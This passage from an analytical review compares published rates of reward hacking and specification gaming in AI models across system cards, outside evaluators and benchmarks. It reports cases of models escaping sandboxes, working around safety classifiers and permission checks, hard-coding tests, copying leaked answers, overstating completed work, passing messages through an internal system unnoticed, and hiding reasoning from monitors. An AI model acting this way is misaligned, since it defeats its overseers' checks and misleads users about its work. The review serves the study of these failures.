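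With this many scenarios, chance can't explain the fall from 21% to 3.1%. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios, too few to show a real difference. All five rates come from scenarios where the model usually has to choose between escaping and failing, so they are probably much higher than the rates in everyday work, where most tasks have an honest solution.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use. The five rates can't show how much of the fall comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

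### Relative claims and absolute rates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, contains both relative claims and an absolute rate. Its summary describes the model as less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Readers can't tell from this comparison whether the model makes false claims in one task in ten or one in ten thousand.

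The absolute rate comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own use of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with the permission checks switched off. It puts these cases at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and says the model was trying to finish the user's task. A completion is a single model response, and an agent may produce many in one session. If each session had 100 completions and each case fell in a different session, a rate of 0.01% per completion would be 1% per session.

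The same model has a rate of less than 0.01% in Anthropic's monitoring and 21% in the weakened sandbox. These figures are compatible because they measure different behaviours in different units, and the sandbox scenarios were built to tempt the model. But a company that wanted to reassure readers and a critic could each quote only the figure that suited them.

The sandbox test also shows that a relative claim can leave out the absolute rate. Anthropic could truthfully have said that Mythos 5.1 escaped 46% less often than Mythos 5, even though it still escaped in about one in five scenarios.

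### Coding tasks that invite or require a hack

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, gives more detail about the company's tests for reward hacking. It uses a definition of reward hacking close to the general definition of specification gaming, and reports results for four models on two sets of coding tasks.

One set consists of difficult problems that Anthropic picked by hand because earlier models had often hacked them, especially by hard-coding (writing the expected answers into the program instead of computing them). Anthropic looked for hacks with a classifier and with held-out tests, which checked whether solutions written for the visible tests also worked on slightly different cases. The hack rate was 0% on both measures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, and 1% on both for Sonnet 4.5. For Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, it was 6% with the classifier and 3% with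 the held-out tests.

Held-out tests can flag an honest solution that contains a mistake, as with the patches of Smith and colleagues, and can miss a hard-coded solution that happens to pass them. For Haiku 4.5 the classifier flagged about twice as many hacks as the held-out tests did, but the rates alone don't show which was more accurate.

Anthropic does not give the number of problems, which makes the zeros less reassuring. If there were 100, a true rate of up to about 3% could still produce no cases. The problems were also of the kind Anthropic trains its models on, so the company may have taught the newer models not to hack problems like these. Choosing problems that earlier models had hacked also favours later models, because some of the earlier hacks will have happened by chance, and a new model would not repeat all of them even if it were just as likely to hack overall.

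The other set contains tasks that Anthropic made impossible to solve. A model could keep trying until it either gave up or hacked. Anthropic ran the tasks first without and then with an instruction to write a general solution, not to hard-code test cases, and to report any unreasonable task. With the instruction, the hacking rate fell from 50% to 23% for Opus 4.6, from 55% to 35% for Opus 4.5, from 53% to 20% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 30% to 23% for Haiku 4.5.

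Anthropic calls the results on both sets a "modest improvement" over Opus 4.5. That is a fair description of a fall from 55% to 50%, but the summary omits that the model still hacked half of the impossible tasks.

The improvement may be due to chance. Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials for this set either, but all eight rates match what 40 trials per model would give after rounding. If there were 40 trials, Opus 4.5 hacked 22 times and Opus 4.6 hacked 20 times, a difference that chance could easily produce.

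### Different figures for the same model

Anthropic repeated a test of impossible coding tasks on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of that model's system card, gives Mythos Preview's rates as 37.5% without the instruction and 20.0% with it. The summary gives Opus 4.6's rates as 45.0% and 37.5%, although Opus 4.6's own system card gave 50% and 23%.

The later pair of figures changes the conclusion about Opus 4.6. Anthropic had reported that it responded better than Opus 4.5 to instructions against hacking. In the original card, the instruction lowered the hacking rate by 27 points for Opus 4.6 and 20 points for Opus 4.5. In the later figures, it lowered the rate for Opus 4.6 by only 7.5 points.

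Anthropic may have changed the tasks, the classifier or the way it ran the model, or the difference may be due to chance. If there were 40 trials each time, the number of cases with the instruction rose from 9 to 15, and a difference of that size between two identical runs would not be very surprising. Whatever the cause, comparing the 50% in one card with the 37.5% in the next would mix a change of model with a change of measurement. Comparing rates within a single card is safer.

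According to the online summary, Mythos Preview also hacks at lower rates than all previous models, which a reader who saw only that comparison would have no reason to check. In the Opus 4.6 card, however, Haiku 4.5 has a rate of 30% without the instruction, lower than Mythos Preview's 37.5%, and Sonnet 4.5 has a rate of 20% with it, the same as Mythos Preview's. The claim could still be correct if Anthropic remeasured these models or compared Mythos Preview with fewer of them.

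### New tests and new kinds of gaming

When the rate on a test reaches 0%, the test can no longer measure improvement, so developers have good reason to replace it. Anthropic kept its older coding tests for Opus 4.6 but added others, partly because people who tried the model had noticed it taking actions without approval.

One new test has more than 100 realistic coding scenarios, such as a bug report in which the user blames the wrong cause. Opus 4.5 graded each transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as honesty, caution and following instructions. Opus 4.6 scored better than its predecessor on most of these qualities. But average grades can't be turned into a rate, because a slightly lower average could come from a few terrible runs or from many mediocre ones.

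Another new test covers agents that operate a computer through its screen. Anthropic made the intended solution impossible but left an obviously unwanted shortcut available, such as credentials that would get the agent past a login. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take the shortcut, but notably more likely to find another workaround without asking, such as making up an email that the task required. Whether gaming rose or fell between the two models depends on whether these workarounds count as gaming.

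*Reward Hacking* reports that Mythos Preview hacked 13.3% of impossible computer-use tasks, or 3.8% when instructed not to hack. Opus 4.6 hacked 24.0% without the instruction and 31.6% with it, so the instruction seems to have made that model hack more often. This could be chance, but it is another reason to doubt that Opus 4.6 reliably follows such instructions.

Anthropic also looked at conversations from people who had agreed to share their data. It compared how often Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 misrepresented how much of a task they had finished, and got opposite answers from two methods:

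- In conversations from one week in January, Opus 4.6 did this more often than Opus 4.5.
- When Anthropic took conversations in which older models had misbehaved and had the two Opus models answer instead, Opus 4.6 did it less often.

Neither method gives a base rate, because both started with conversations that users had rated or that classifiers had flagged as harmful. Anthropic warns that the second method can be biased too. If the new model asks a question or uses a tool earlier than the old one did, Anthropic often can't score its response.

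### Answers that the agent can look up

An agent with internet access may find the answers to a test instead of working them out. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require long web searches. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had sometimes identified which benchmark it was taking, then found the encrypted or encoded answers online and decoded them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts two successful and sixteen failed attempts of this kind in independent runs.

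Rogero does not give the total number of runs. If all 18 attempts came from a single pass through the questions, the rate of attempts was 1.4% and the rate of successes 0.16%. But Anthropic ran the benchmark in several configurations, including one with a team of agents and others with different limits on how much text the model could process. If the 18 attempts came from several passes, the rates would be lower.

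Anthropic's changes to its published scores give a firmer count. An improved detector flagged 11 questions, or 0.9% of the benchmark, for which the team of agents had found an unintended solution. The two successes may be among them. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right. The score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

In the best single-agent run, the improved detector found three cases that the original one had missed. It also found three more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, where Anthropic had already used a model to review every transcript and people to check whatever it flagged. Even a careful search can therefore give only a minimum count.

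### Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found a much higher rate on SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's tasks come from real changes to software projects, and an agent has to write code that passes new tests without breaking anything else. OpenAI says the public part has 731 tasks.

Naman Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor built an agent to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw the problem and everything the model did, but not whether the solution passed. It judged that for 63% of the successful solutions, the model had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one. In 57% of all runs, the model had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had found the fix in the project's stored history.

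The 63% is a share of successful runs, not of all runs. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% under the standard conditions. If that score comes from the same 731 runs, about 637 runs succeeded, and about 400 of those, or 55% of all runs, used a known fix. The auditor found the web pattern alone in slightly more than 55% of runs, so a few of the agents that copied a fix probably still failed the tests.

Jain doesn't report how often the auditor was wrong. It is fairly easy to judge a case where an agent downloaded a fix and pasted it in, but harder when the agent read a fix and then wrote similar code. Jain could have estimated the error rate by having people check a random sample of the auditor's verdicts.

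Cursor also reran the benchmark with the project history hidden and almost all internet access blocked. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of about 103 tasks. If it had originally copied a fix for every one of those tasks, it could still solve roughly three quarters of all the tasks where it had copied, which means it often copied an answer it didn't need. The drop is only a rough measure of the benefit from copying because the restrictions also removed legitimate help such as online documentation.

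Jain concludes that reward hacking is far more common in newer models than in older ones. His evidence is the size of the drop in scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, the score at the highest effort setting fell by 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. This fits his conclusion, but the audit counted cases for only one model, and an older model might look up answers just as often and gain less from it. Effort also matters, since Opus 4.8 lost only 3.8 points at its "high" setting, two steps below the maximum. The OpenAI GPT models in the comparison lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points, and GPT-5.5 lost no more than GPT-5.4 at the same settings.

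Jain also cautions that Cursor's copies of the tasks predated an update that removed later fixes from the project history, so the 9% would probably be lower with the current version. Jain adds that agents tried to hack more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It has its own coding model, Composer 2.5, and its own benchmark, CursorBench, which Jain recommends over public ones because its tasks come from private projects. Doubts about public benchmarks make CursorBench look better, and CursorBench is already influential enough that Anthropic includes it in the card for Mythos 5.1. But Jain also reports that Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the largest drop in the study, and says that Cursor doesn't consider the model's standard score reliable. Publishing this suggests that Cursor wasn't only trying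 to embarrass its competitors.

### Gaming during training

Developers also see gaming that never reaches users. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that a model in training gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend and reached about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. Staff became suspicious because the model had not improved in the same way on other benchmarks, and they found an exploit. Results that were too good had similarly revealed the gaming in Robert Feldt's work on aircraft brakes.

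Alibaba's Qwen team had a similar problem with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Rogero reports that when the team blocked certain actions on GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. He reproduces a chart of the model's score during training, with and without a program that blocks hacks. Such a chart can show how much hacking adds to a score, but not what share of runs contained a hack.

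In a stranger case, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. Users could see this, but only OpenAI had the records needed to explain it, and it traced the cause to its training. To give its models more personality, the company had created a reward model for a "Nerdy" persona, which scored answers higher if they mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their answers to train further models.

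### The published figures compared

The table lists these figures by model, newest first. "Not given" means the named source leaves the detail out. "Warned" means the developer had told the model not to hack.

| Model and source | Tasks | Kind of task | Number | What counts as a case | Detector | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security | Weakened sandbox | Mostly impossible without escaping | Over 1,800 scenarios | Using credentials or files from outside | Not given | 3.1% |
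| Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | Internal use | Normal | Not given in the summary | Working around classifiers or permission checks | Internal monitoring | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Opus 4.8, Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Normal, with fixes online | 731 runs | Retrieving a known fix | AI auditor | 63% of successes |
| Mythos Preview, *Reward Hacking* | Coding | Impossible | Not given | Hacking the task | Not given | 37.5%; warned, 20.0% |
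| Mythos Preview, *Reward Hacking* | Computer use | Impossible | Not given | Hacking the task | Not given | 13.3%; warned, 3.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Rogero | SWE-bench Verified, during training | Normal, with fixes online | Not given | Getting around a block on GitHub | Not given | Not given |
| Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Coding | Prone to hacking | Not given | Hard-coding and similar hacks | Classifier | 0% |
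| Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Coding | Prone to hacking | Not given | Failing held-out tests | Held-out tests | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Coding | Impossible | Not given | Hacking instead of giving up | Classifier | 50%; warned, 23% |
| Opus 4.6, Anthropic | BrowseComp, team of agents | Normal, with answers online | 1,266 questions | Unintended solution | Improved detection pipeline | 0.9% |

Opus 4.6 alone has reward hacking rates of 0%, 0.9%, 23% and 50%, so quoting any one of them as "the" rate for that model would be misleading.

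### What developers gain from publishing

A company publishes a system card when it wants people to start using its new model, so it gains from showing that the model behaves better than the last one. It can choose which tests to run, which older models to include and whether to give a rate or only a comparison. These choices can favor the new model without any dishonesty. A team that has worked for months to reduce hard-coding will naturally test for it, and may not notice that the model now games its tasks in a different way.

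The security company Gray Swan tested models from several developers and found rates of reward hacking from 0.8% to 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A developer near the top of that range has little reason to publish its own rate, so the companies that do publish may be the ones with better results, or they may just be more open.

Anthropic has published many results that reflect badly on it. It reported the 50% rate for Opus 4.6, lowered its benchmark scores after finding more cheating, and acknowledged that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in an overall audit of behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that got around limits on their tools or reached data behind a paywall. Some of the cases involved websites of US government agencies. The company withheld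 the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These disclosures make Anthropic's other figures more believable, but they don't let outsiders check those figures.

Outsiders also can't measure these rates themselves, because nobody but the developers has records on the same scale. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in relevant transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second, larger search, covering about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

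The four incidents found in 481 million transcripts don't give a rate of specification gaming, because the search covered only one kind of misconduct. It began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed only 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. It would probably have missed an agent that hard-coded the answers to a test without going online. A company that can search 481 million transcripts could also count the hacks in a random sample of them, which would come much closer to a base rate than any test with impossible tasks.

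A company that has the records may still not notice what is in them. Rogero cites a talk in which OpenAI staff said their models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to each other. OpenAI didn't know until the system crashed in July 2026.

A developer can also make its own detector less reliable by training a model against it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text for signs of hacking. Rogero reports that if a developer includes the monitor's verdicts in the training reward, the model may learn to hide its reasoning and keep hacking. The published rate would then fall even though the behaviour had not changed. A rate is therefore more convincing if the developer states whether it trained the model against the detector used to measure the rate.

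## Rates measured by outside evaluators and benchmarks

Outside evaluators usually can't search a developer's transcripts, so most of them run models on tasks they chose or built. The meaning of their rates depends largely on where those tasks came from.

### Ordinary capability tests

Designers normally try to close every loophole in a capability test. A gaming rate measured on such a test applies to other work only if loopholes are about as common there.

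METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives rates for an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks, which is roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, METR found it in every run.

In one example, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring program had already computed the right answer for comparison, and o3 wrote code that found this answer in memory and returned it. The code also switched off the mechanism that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so o3's program appeared to take almost no time.

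METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because agents could read the whole scoring function. The tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software. An overall rate for o3 would depend on the mix of tasks. An evaluator with nine HCAST runs for every RE-Bench run would report about 3.6%, and one with equal numbers of each would report about 15%.

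METR has a human baseline for these tasks, which most studies of gaming lack. It paid people to attempt them, with a financial incentive to score well, and knows of only one case in which someone gamed a task the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions they did.

METR also tested whether instructions would help. It ran o3 20 times with each of five prompts on a single task and counted the runs in which the model's first response described a plan to hack. Rogero reprints the results:

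| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

None of the additions made a clear difference. But with 20 runs per prompt, even a fall from 16 runs with hacking to 10 would not have been statistically significant, so METR could have missed a moderate effect. The hacking probably didn't come from misunderstanding the task, because when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics chip followed the user's intention, it answered no all ten times.

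For its early 2026 risk report, METR also looked at tasks that take people more than eight hours. Agents had cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed. Like Cursor's 63%, this is a share of successes, and the share of all runs could be much lower. The 16% can't be compared directly with the 0.7% for o3, which is a share of all runs and includes failed attempts to hack.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that any participating company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The 16% figure therefore doesn't show which developer's models cheat most.

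A much higher figure from the same period comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI in which an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Rogero quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version. The model tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading material from the testing software. This is the rate of attempted hacks, not successful ones, and it could be very different in a later version with fewer loopholes.

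The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, looked for cheating in transcripts it had collected for other purposes. It used a language model to search them, and people checked every successful case. Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, report the share of runs that succeeded through cheating in late 2025, and describe these rates as lower bounds:

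- 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where agents found the answers online.
- 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, where agents looked up newer versions of the code, and another 0.2% where they gamed the tests.
- 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a known security flaw, and agents instead crashed the server by other means.

CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It detected five cases of test gaming, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, which removed checks from the code or added special logic for the tests. o4-mini's rate was 1.0%, and the other four models had no detected cases. On CVE-Bench, which has only 15 tasks, several models exploited the same few loopholes, so closing those would have removed much of the 4.8% rate.

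CAISI also found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret string that solves a Cybench challenge, some in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited the test files in eight tasks, which did not help it because the scoring software restores the original files before grading. A less careful evaluator might have recorded those eight edits as successful hacks, or as honest passes.

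### Tasks that rule out honest success

Some researchers, including Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, build an opportunity for gaming into every task. Their rates therefore estimate the propensity to game when there is an opportunity, not the base rate of gaming.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures the rate of gaming as the share of coding tasks a model passes when honest success is impossible. The researchers took tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model change the unit tests to contradict the written description. In a task about counting certain integers, for example, the correct answer is 2 but the changed test requires 3. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and stop if the tests are wrong, so the researchers count every pass as gaming.

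This removes the need for a judge, although a few passes may not involve specification gaming. When the researchers hid the tests, pass rates fell almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from agents that had written flexible code to allow for unexpected tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks built from SWE-bench, which involve several files, when a single expected value was wrong. It passed 54% of another version of these tasks, in which a new test contradicted an existing one. On short programming problems with a single wrong expected value, it passed 2.9%.

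Instructions had a much larger effect here than in METR's experiment with o3. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered it only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model stop and ask for human help on those tasks reduced the rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A rate from an impossible task should therefore be published with the exact instructions, including whether the agent could give up.

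### Tasks with an optional shortcut

Every task in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) has an honest solution. In one task, the agent must search a large log file for certain records. An honest solution takes about eight steps, but a nearby folder that the instructions don't mention contains the finished list. In one run, o3 found the folder and copied the list in two steps. Software flags a run if the agent reads a file with the finished answer, skips required work or changes the scoring code, even if the final answer is right.

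Across 13 models, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit, for instance by removing the agent's access to some files and checking each step. The average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks the models solved barely changed.

The large gaps between models are more trustworthy than the exact rates, especially the smallest ones. Thaman reports 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on one family of tasks, but describes only ten instances of six steps for each family. That gives 60 observations, so a single exploit would produce a rate of 1.7%.

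Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted the same two shortcuts in 89 existing command-line tasks for agents. For each task, they put the reference solution and the tests in a folder named "admin". File watchers record every time the agent opens or changes one of these files, so no human or model has to judge a transcript.

Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. When the agents were warned that the environment might contain a vulnerability and told to avoid it, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 15.9%, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. An explicit instruction not to read the folder lowered the rates to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.3% for Gemini. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a designer who knew about a particular loophole could close it.

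Roth and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds on reward hacking, since agents may use loopholes that nobody planted. But this assumes that every opened file is a hack. They say that a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, yet the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for. An agent without a warning could reasonably think it was allowed to read them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. This is hard to call cheating, though it would still invalidate a test score. The rates from runs with a warning are better evidence of gaming.

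*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows that a model's rate of gaming can vary widely with the type of shortcut. It tested 12 models in text games planted with four kinds of exploit. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution, but it exploited a planted bug in 28% of trajectories, each of which consisted of three games in a row. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of trajectories but edited them in only 5.7%.

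The command-line study also found that gaming rates varied by benchmark. Four of its models gamed 78% to 100% of the tasks they tried from ImpossibleBench, but at most 2% of those from EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking in coding. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four, but gamed the ImpossibleBench tasks least often.

### Shortcuts in the data

In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) hid the shortcuts in data. Agents had to build statistical models that predict a value from 50 measurements. In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a device, and each entity has its own offset that the measurements don't reveal. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test data, so an agent can score well by looking up each entity's average. The hidden test data contain only new entities, so the lookup is useless there.

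Two AI judges classified an average of 57.1% of runs as reward hacking across seven agents and three tasks. The rate was 82.5% for the task with repeated entities and 72.5% for the one in which test rows had near-duplicates in the training data. It was 16.3% for the third task, whose labels were coin flips that no honest method could predict. That rate was lower partly because the judges' instructions excluded agents that looked at the test labels but didn't build them into their final solution.

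The overall rate fell as the datasets grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues think larger datasets make the legitimate pattern easier to find. The task with repeated entities didn't follow this trend, and they suggest that the lookup remained the easiest way to get a high score there.

Some of these runs may not count as gaming. If a company will always use its predictions on the same devices, learning each device's average is good practice. Half of the runs used a prompt that set only the goal of a high score, with no mention that the solution should work on new data. The other half used a prompt with a warning against such shortcuts, and the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. The 54.0% is therefore stronger evidence of gaming than the headline figure.

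Kimi K2.5 had by far the lowest rate of the agents, 20.8%, mostly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs with at least one experiment, the rate was 46.8%, close to the 50.0% for GPT-5.4.

### A gap between two sets of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or an operating system kernel, with visible tests for each feature. Held-out tests then check whether the features work together, as the written specification requires. The paper reports the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests, rather than a count of gaming cases. A program that passes all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones has a gap of 65 percentage points.

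In the most blatant case, an agent had to write a compiler. It used an existing compiler to work out the results for the visible tests, then stored them in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search program discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests. The program selected candidates much as a fitness function does in evolutionary computation, although a language model wrote the candidates.

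Zhao and colleagues say such deliberate exploits are rare. More often, an agent builds each feature separately and the features fail when a test combines them. For example, a database might join tables and group rows correctly, but fail when a query does both. Such a program passes the visible tests without meeting the specification, so it fits the broad definition of specification gaming. But the agent could equally have tried to meet the specification and lacked the skill. The gap doesn't show which explanation is right, just as failures on held-out tests didn't for Smith and colleagues' patches.

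The gap tends to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, but length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The runs listed for the three coding tools add up to 1,912, although the stated total is 2,046. The missing 134 runs might change an exact average, but they don't affect the finding that visible scores can greatly overstate quality.

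### Coding sessions with real users

A rate measured in real use comes closest to the base rate, but it applies only to people whose work resembles the sampled sessions.

Rogero describes *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild*, a study that the research lab Transluce published in August 2026. Transluce examined real coding sessions for "overselling", in which an agent lies about its success, and "monitor evasion", in which it weakens the processes meant to check its work. Both were common in a collection called SWE-chat, and Transluce judged the behaviour "severe", meaning flagrant or highly consequential, in nearly 2% of the transcripts.

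For someone who starts ten sessions a day, 2% would mean a severe case about once a week. But like METR's chart of incidents, this rate doesn't measure specification gaming. An agent can game badly written tests and honestly report what it did, or find no loophole and still claim success. If the objective is user approval, overselling could also count as gaming, but someone would have to show that the false claim was likely to win approval.

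Rogero doesn't give the number of sessions or explain how Transluce decided that a case was severe, and a slightly stricter threshold could change a rate of 2% a lot. Still, the 2% figure is the only one here from ordinary users. It is far below the rates for impossible tasks, as one would expect if most real tasks can be solved honestly, but the definitions differ too much for a direct comparison.

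### Do more capable models game more often?

Rogero concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models reward hack more. Cursor's report found that they generally do, except for the GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same trend, except for the Claude models, while *SpecBench* found the opposite. These studies disagree partly because they measure different things.

In *ImpossibleBench*, models that did better on the original tasks generally had higher rates of gaming on the impossible versions. The Claude models, compared together, are an exception. When one expected value was wrong, the rate was 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54% for Claude Opus 4.1. Between the two newer models, however, the more capable Opus 4.1 had the slightly higher rate. The order would also fit if Anthropic's later training reduced gaming and capability had little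 effect.

The benchmark also counts only successful gaming, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that never tries. Measured rates may therefore rise with capability even if models don't try to cheat more often. CAISI found many more attempts than successes, which is consistent with this concern.

*SpecBench* has a bias in the other direction. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, and the stronger ones passed more of the held-out tests, so the gap between their two pass rates was smaller. A model that was better at programming would have a smaller gap even if it were no more honest. Zhao and colleagues also measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which they acknowledge is only a rough measure. Their result shows that stronger models more often write working programs, but it is weak evidence that these models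 are less inclined to exploit tests.

Thaman's results allow a more direct check because they give both the share of tasks each model solved and the exploit rate. The table sorts the models by the share solved. The hard variants have more data, tighter limits and other complications, but offer the same shortcuts.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
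| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
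| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

The two most successful models have almost the same success rate, but one never used an exploit on the standard tasks and the other did so in 11.8% of cases. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and the exploit rate on the standard tasks is weak, at about 0.26. With so few models, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size.

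Training seems to explain more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, although R1-Zero solved only slightly more tasks. Thaman notes that their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. In all four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, the version with further training also gamed more.

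Task difficulty also matters, and this may reconcile some of the findings. Every model in the table had a higher rate on the hard variants, and Roth, Samanta and colleagues found that most models exploited their text games more as the games became harder. A more capable model may therefore game less on a fixed set of tasks, because it can solve more of them honestly. If people then give it harder work, its rate in practice could stay the same or rise. The coin-flip task in *BaitBench* is an exception, since honest success was impossible but the rate was lower than in the other two tasks.

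Gaming can also distort the measure of capability. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same test software, and that METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of the model's capabilities. If an evaluator counts cheated runs as successes, a model that cheats more will look more capable, and cheating and capability will appear to rise together. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini also found gaming among the passes on their original, solvable tasks, so their measure of capability may have this problem.

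Roth, Samanta and colleagues avoid it by also reporting how often each model won the games in which it used no exploit. The correlation between this win rate and the exploit rate is about 0.33 across their 12 models. Without Gemma 4, a small model with few wins and few exploits, it falls to about 0.08.

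## How the definition, the denominator and the detector change a rate

One set of runs can produce very different rates of gaming. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) describe their runs in enough detail for readers to calculate several. They gave 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent had ten minutes per problem and worked in a folder containing the problem statement, a file for its solution, most of the tests and a script for running them. It could edit any of these files.

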